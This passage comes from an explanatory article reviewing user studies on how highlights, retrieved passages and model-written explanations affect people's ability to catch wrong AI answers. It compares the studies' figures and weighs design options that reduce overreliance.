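On average, repeating the question added 1.7 points, and tagging only the question or only the answer added almost nothing to that. Tagging both added another 2.4 points, so the benefit of tagging seems to come from linking the answer to the question. This is narrower than the conclusion of Nguyen and colleagues that every component helps independently. About a third of the 2.4 points comes from a single result, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 70.0% to 89.5% on one set of algebra questions.

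In a larger comparison, with two models, 17 datasets and five runs, the effects were smaller but the order was the same. Accuracy was 85.4% with an ordinary chain of thought, 85.9% with a repeated question and 87.2% with highlights.

Moving the tags in the worked answers to random phrases lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, though accuracy stayed 1.2 points above ordinary chain of thought. This control is weaker than tagging random words in the test question itself, because a model can still tag sensible phrases despite the bad examples.

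As with citations, matching colours show that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but not that the model used it.

### Faster decisions and more missed errors

To test whether highlights help people, Nguyen and colleagues asked 63 students to judge ten answers each as correct or incorrect. The questions came from an arithmetic dataset and a reading-comprehension dataset, and half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw highlighted answers, while the other saw the same answers with the highlights removed. Everyone had two minutes per answer.

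| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Right answers that users recognised as right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that users recognised as wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights saved users 15 seconds per answer, about a quarter of the time. Users also recognised slightly more right answers, but they accepted 45% of the wrong ones, compared with 28% without highlights. Highlights seem to have made people more likely to accept any answer, whether right or wrong.

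The loss on wrong answers is better established than the gain on right ones. If the published spreads are standard deviations across users and the two groups were about the same size, the 5.7-point gain is smaller than its standard error of about 6.2 points, while the 17.4-point loss is about 2.6 times its standard error. Time-outs may account for some of the loss, however, because the researchers recorded them as judgements of "incorrect", which raises the slower group's accuracy on wrong answers and lowers it on right ones.

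Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless estimate that highlights would improve people's judgements in practice, because models are usually right. If M is the model's accuracy, a user's expected accuracy is:

M × (share of right answers recognised) + (1 − M) × (share of wrong answers recognised)

With the figures from the study, highlights help overall if M is above about 75%. Many models exceed that on these datasets, but the calculation leaves out an obvious alternative, which is to accept every answer without checking. Take 1,000 answers from a model that is right 90% of the time:

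| | With highlights | Without highlights | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 140 | 191 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 45 | 28 | 100 |
| Correct judgements | 81.5% | 78.2% | 90.0% |

By this measure, not checking at all beats both groups. It does so whenever the model is right more than about 78% of the time, which covers nearly all of the range in which highlights appear to help. People check answers because accepting a wrong one usually costs more than rejecting a right one. In this example, highlights do more harm than good once a missed error costs about three times as much as a false alarm. A wrong dose or a fictitious legal case easily meets that condition. (The example assumes that people would judge a mostly correct set of answers as they judged a half-wrong one. They might well check less carefully.)

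Highlights didn't reliably help language models check answers either. When Nguyen and colleagues asked six models to judge answers, some did better with highlights and others did worse.

### A document, some passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check information that an AI system has extracted from documents. Their 162 participants, 54 in each group, judged answers about three news articles on wildlife conservation. The answers covered points such as a study's location, its main finding and the threats to the animal. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had a language model write plausible wrong answers. For example, it replaced a finding that feeding predators reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22% with made-up figures about breeding success and predator sightings.

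One group had the full article. The second had the three paragraphs that a keyword search ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third had a written explanation from a language model. The second and third groups could not open the article.

The last two rows of the table are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Retrieved paragraphs | Model's explanation |
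|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

People who read explanations missed more than half of the errors. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because they accepted almost every answer and most were right. The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant, so a study that reported only time and accuracy could have recommended explanations as the fastest method.

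Researchers call this overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. The participants were unaware of it, and their average confidence was almost the same in all three groups, at 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5. People who read explanations trusted them no more than the other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs. But they rated their trust in the system that produced the answers at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for readers of the full article.

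However, the experiment's design put explanations at a disadvantage. Participants were told that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not, but the prompt instructed the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". Although the model sometimes objected to wrong answers anyway, most readers would expect a checker to be more neutral. The result shows how much an explanation can harm people's judgment when it is written to defend the answer. Explanations from a model prompted to look for errors might do much better.

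However, participants who used the retrieved paragraphs rejected about 16% of the right answers, compared with 9% for the full article and 2% for explanations. For simple answers such as a location, all three groups were about equally accurate. For answers that drew on several parts of an article, such as lists and summaries, people with the full text were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also somewhat more accurate than those with paragraphs, though that difference could be due to chance. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm them.

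The detection rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday use. The researchers excluded responses to an article if the participant had hardly opened the supporting information, but a busy user can skip it every time. But professional data curators have more reason to look for mistakes than paid volunteers reading about wildlife.

### Evidence that supports either answer

A highlight can persuade people of a wrong answer because a long text often contains something that supports one. In *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019) built programs to find such support. They assigned each program one option of a multiple-choice question, right or wrong, and the program picked the sentence that would most convince a question-answering model of that option. People then read only that sentence and answered the question.

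One of their dialogues is about how life might change over the next 50 years. The question asks what the speakers are discussing, and the right answer is "Possible changes in the future". Near the middle, one speaker says "That's only my personal imagination!", and someone who read only that line could easily choose "People's imagination" instead.

These results are for 100 questions from RACE, the school exam questions that PALRACE is based on. The last row is calculated from the other two, given that each question has one right option and three wrong ones and that the programs argued for all four equally often.

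| | No sentence | Sentence chosen by a program | Sentence chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers chose the supported option when it was right | 52.5% | 74.6% | 75.1% |
| Readers chose the supported option when it was wrong | 15.8% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| Chance that the supported option was right if a reader chose it | 53% | 44% | 45% |

Seeing a single sentence chosen to support a wrong answer roughly doubled the share of readers who picked that answer. Chosen sentences were better at promoting right answers than wrong ones, so the passages did limit what a selector could argue. But a reader's agreement became a less reliable sign that an answer was right. Readers who chose a particular option were right 53% of the time when they had seen no sentence, and 44% of the time when they had seen one picked to support that option.

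A real model usually highlights support for its best guess rather than for a randomly assigned option, so its highlights would accompany right answers more often than these did. But the reader can't tell whether a given highlight supports a right answer or a wrong one. If a selector can find a convincing sentence for most wrong answers as well as for most right ones, a convincing sentence is weak evidence that the answer is right. Readers who treat it as a fair sample of the text will be too confident.

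### How short a highlight can be

Short rationales make the problem worse. Designers of select-then-answer models often aim for the shortest rationale that still gives the right prediction, because they assume people find short rationales easier to understand. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, using a model that can produce a rationale of any chosen length.

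They took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and showed people between 10% and 50% of the words. Everything else was hidden, and people had to guess whether the full review was positive or negative. Another group saw random selections of the same length. At 10%, people were right 61% of the time with the model's rationales and 63% of the time with random words. At greater lengths the model's rationales did better, as these F1 scores show:

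| Share of the review shown | Negative reviews: model's rationale | Negative reviews: random words | Positive reviews: model's rationale | Positive reviews: random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that people get most of the information they need from around 40% of a text. That may hold only for film reviews, because reviewers repeat their opinion many times. A contract or a recipe could have one decisive line, and showing readers a fixed percentage of the text would not guarantee that they see it.

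In one example of a bad short rationale, a selector keeps "life-affirming" but drops the "not" that precedes it, so the reader sees a positive phrase from a negative opinion. PALRACE's readers also did worse with only a few marked words on questions about a whole passage, even though people had chosen those words.

### Why selected evidence hides mistakes

In each of these experiments, readers needed information outside the selected evidence to spot the mistake. For example, users in the study by Nguyen and colleagues accepted a wrong answer to a question about how many field goals Garrett Hartley kicked in the fourth quarter of an American football game. The passage mentions a 46-yard kick and a 19-yard kick, and then, two sentences later, a "game-ending 37-yard field goal". The model highlighted the first two and answered "2". The highlighted facts are true and the answer follows from them,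 so a reader can find the error only by checking the unhighlighted sentence about the third kick.

The third kick was still on the screen, so highlighting some phrases can lead readers to miss others even when nothing is deleted. Readers may see that the coloured phrases in the answer match those in the question and check no further. The shorter decision times fit this explanation, though the study didn't track what people read.

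Missing context can't explain every error. In another accepted answer, the model highlighted the right numbers but then multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. The highlights were complete, but they drew attention to the numbers the model had copied correctly and away from the calculation.

Removing context doesn't always cause overreliance either. In Irons and colleagues' study, people who used retrieved paragraphs caught at least as many errors as people who had the whole article, even though the paragraphs left out most of it. This is probably because of how the text was selected. A keyword search finds paragraphs on the same topic as the answer, whether or not they agree with it. For the made-up finding about predator feeding, it would tend to return the paragraph with the real numbers, which contradict the answer. A model prompted to justify the answer may leave out those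 numbers because they don't support it.

This also affects how developers should use human rationales. Annotators usually mark the reason a given label is right, so a selector that copies them learns to find support for a label. That is unhelpful when the predicted label is wrong, and Strout and colleagues may have seen this in their handful of misclassified reviews.

### Designs that reduce overreliance

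The simplest improvement is to show source text that the system didn't choose for its agreement with the answer. In Irons and colleagues' study, people caught about twice as many errors with retrieved paragraphs as with explanations, and still worked faster than with the full article. For lists and summaries, the full document should be one click away. Irons and colleagues propose offering several kinds of support together, but tested each one alone.

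Another option is to show the best evidence for every candidate answer. Perez and colleagues had their programs compete, each adding a sentence for its own option, and people answered from the combined selection:

| What people read | RACE | DREAM (dialogues) |
|---|---|---|
| Full passage | 82.3% | 93.0% |
| Best competing selection, about 20% of the passage | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
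| First sentences of the passage | 61.8% | 68.5% |
| Nothing | 52.5% | 43.3% |

On RACE, people kept about 90% of their accuracy when they read three sentences instead of eighteen. The advantage over sentences that resemble the question is only three to five points, and the competing figures are the best of several methods tested on 100 questions. The researchers also measured how well people answered questions, not how well they caught a model's mistakes. The principle is still useful, because a reader who had seen the best evidence for "2" and for "3" field goals would probably have noticed the third kick.

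Irons and colleagues cite claim-checking studies in which language-model explanations that gave arguments for and against a claim reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it. They also cite a study in which answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure" lowered people's trust in the system and made their judgements more accurate.

*PaperTrail* (2026) reviews several related experiments. In one, explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike, while sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported it on right ones. In another, marking uncertain words or withholding the direct answer reduced overreliance, but often took people more time and didn't reliably help them decide when to trust the system. A highlight that makes people accept more answers, or a warning that makes them reject more, doesn't help them judge those answers if it affects right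 and wrong ones alike.

Evidence helps people judge an answer only if they look at it. According to *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), earlier studies found that people often don't open linked sources, and that just having sources can make an answer seem more credible. People who checked the sources became better at judging when to rely on the answer, although some overreliance remained. These findings suggest that giving people links they don't open may be worse than giving them none.

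In *Show me the evidence*, Warren and colleagues (2026) tried to make checking easier. Their participants decided whether to accept an AI system's verdict on a factual claim, and could click to reveal two evidence passages on the same page. Sun reports that 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim and only three people opened none. Participants said they relied on the evidence more than on anything else, whether or not the system also gave an explanation. They found explanations useful mainly for spotting where the system might be unreliable. But people can open a passage without finding an error in it, and participants in a fact-checking experiment are probably more diligent than someone with a quick question.

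In many real conversations, the chatbot gives users no source they can open. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's response and the user's reply. Of the responses, 31.9% attributed a statement to some source, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Users were somewhat more likely to check or challenge a response that mentioned sources or expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty was the only cue associated more with checking than with challenging, and the difference was small. These are associations in ordinary chats, so they don't show that uncertain wording made anyone check.
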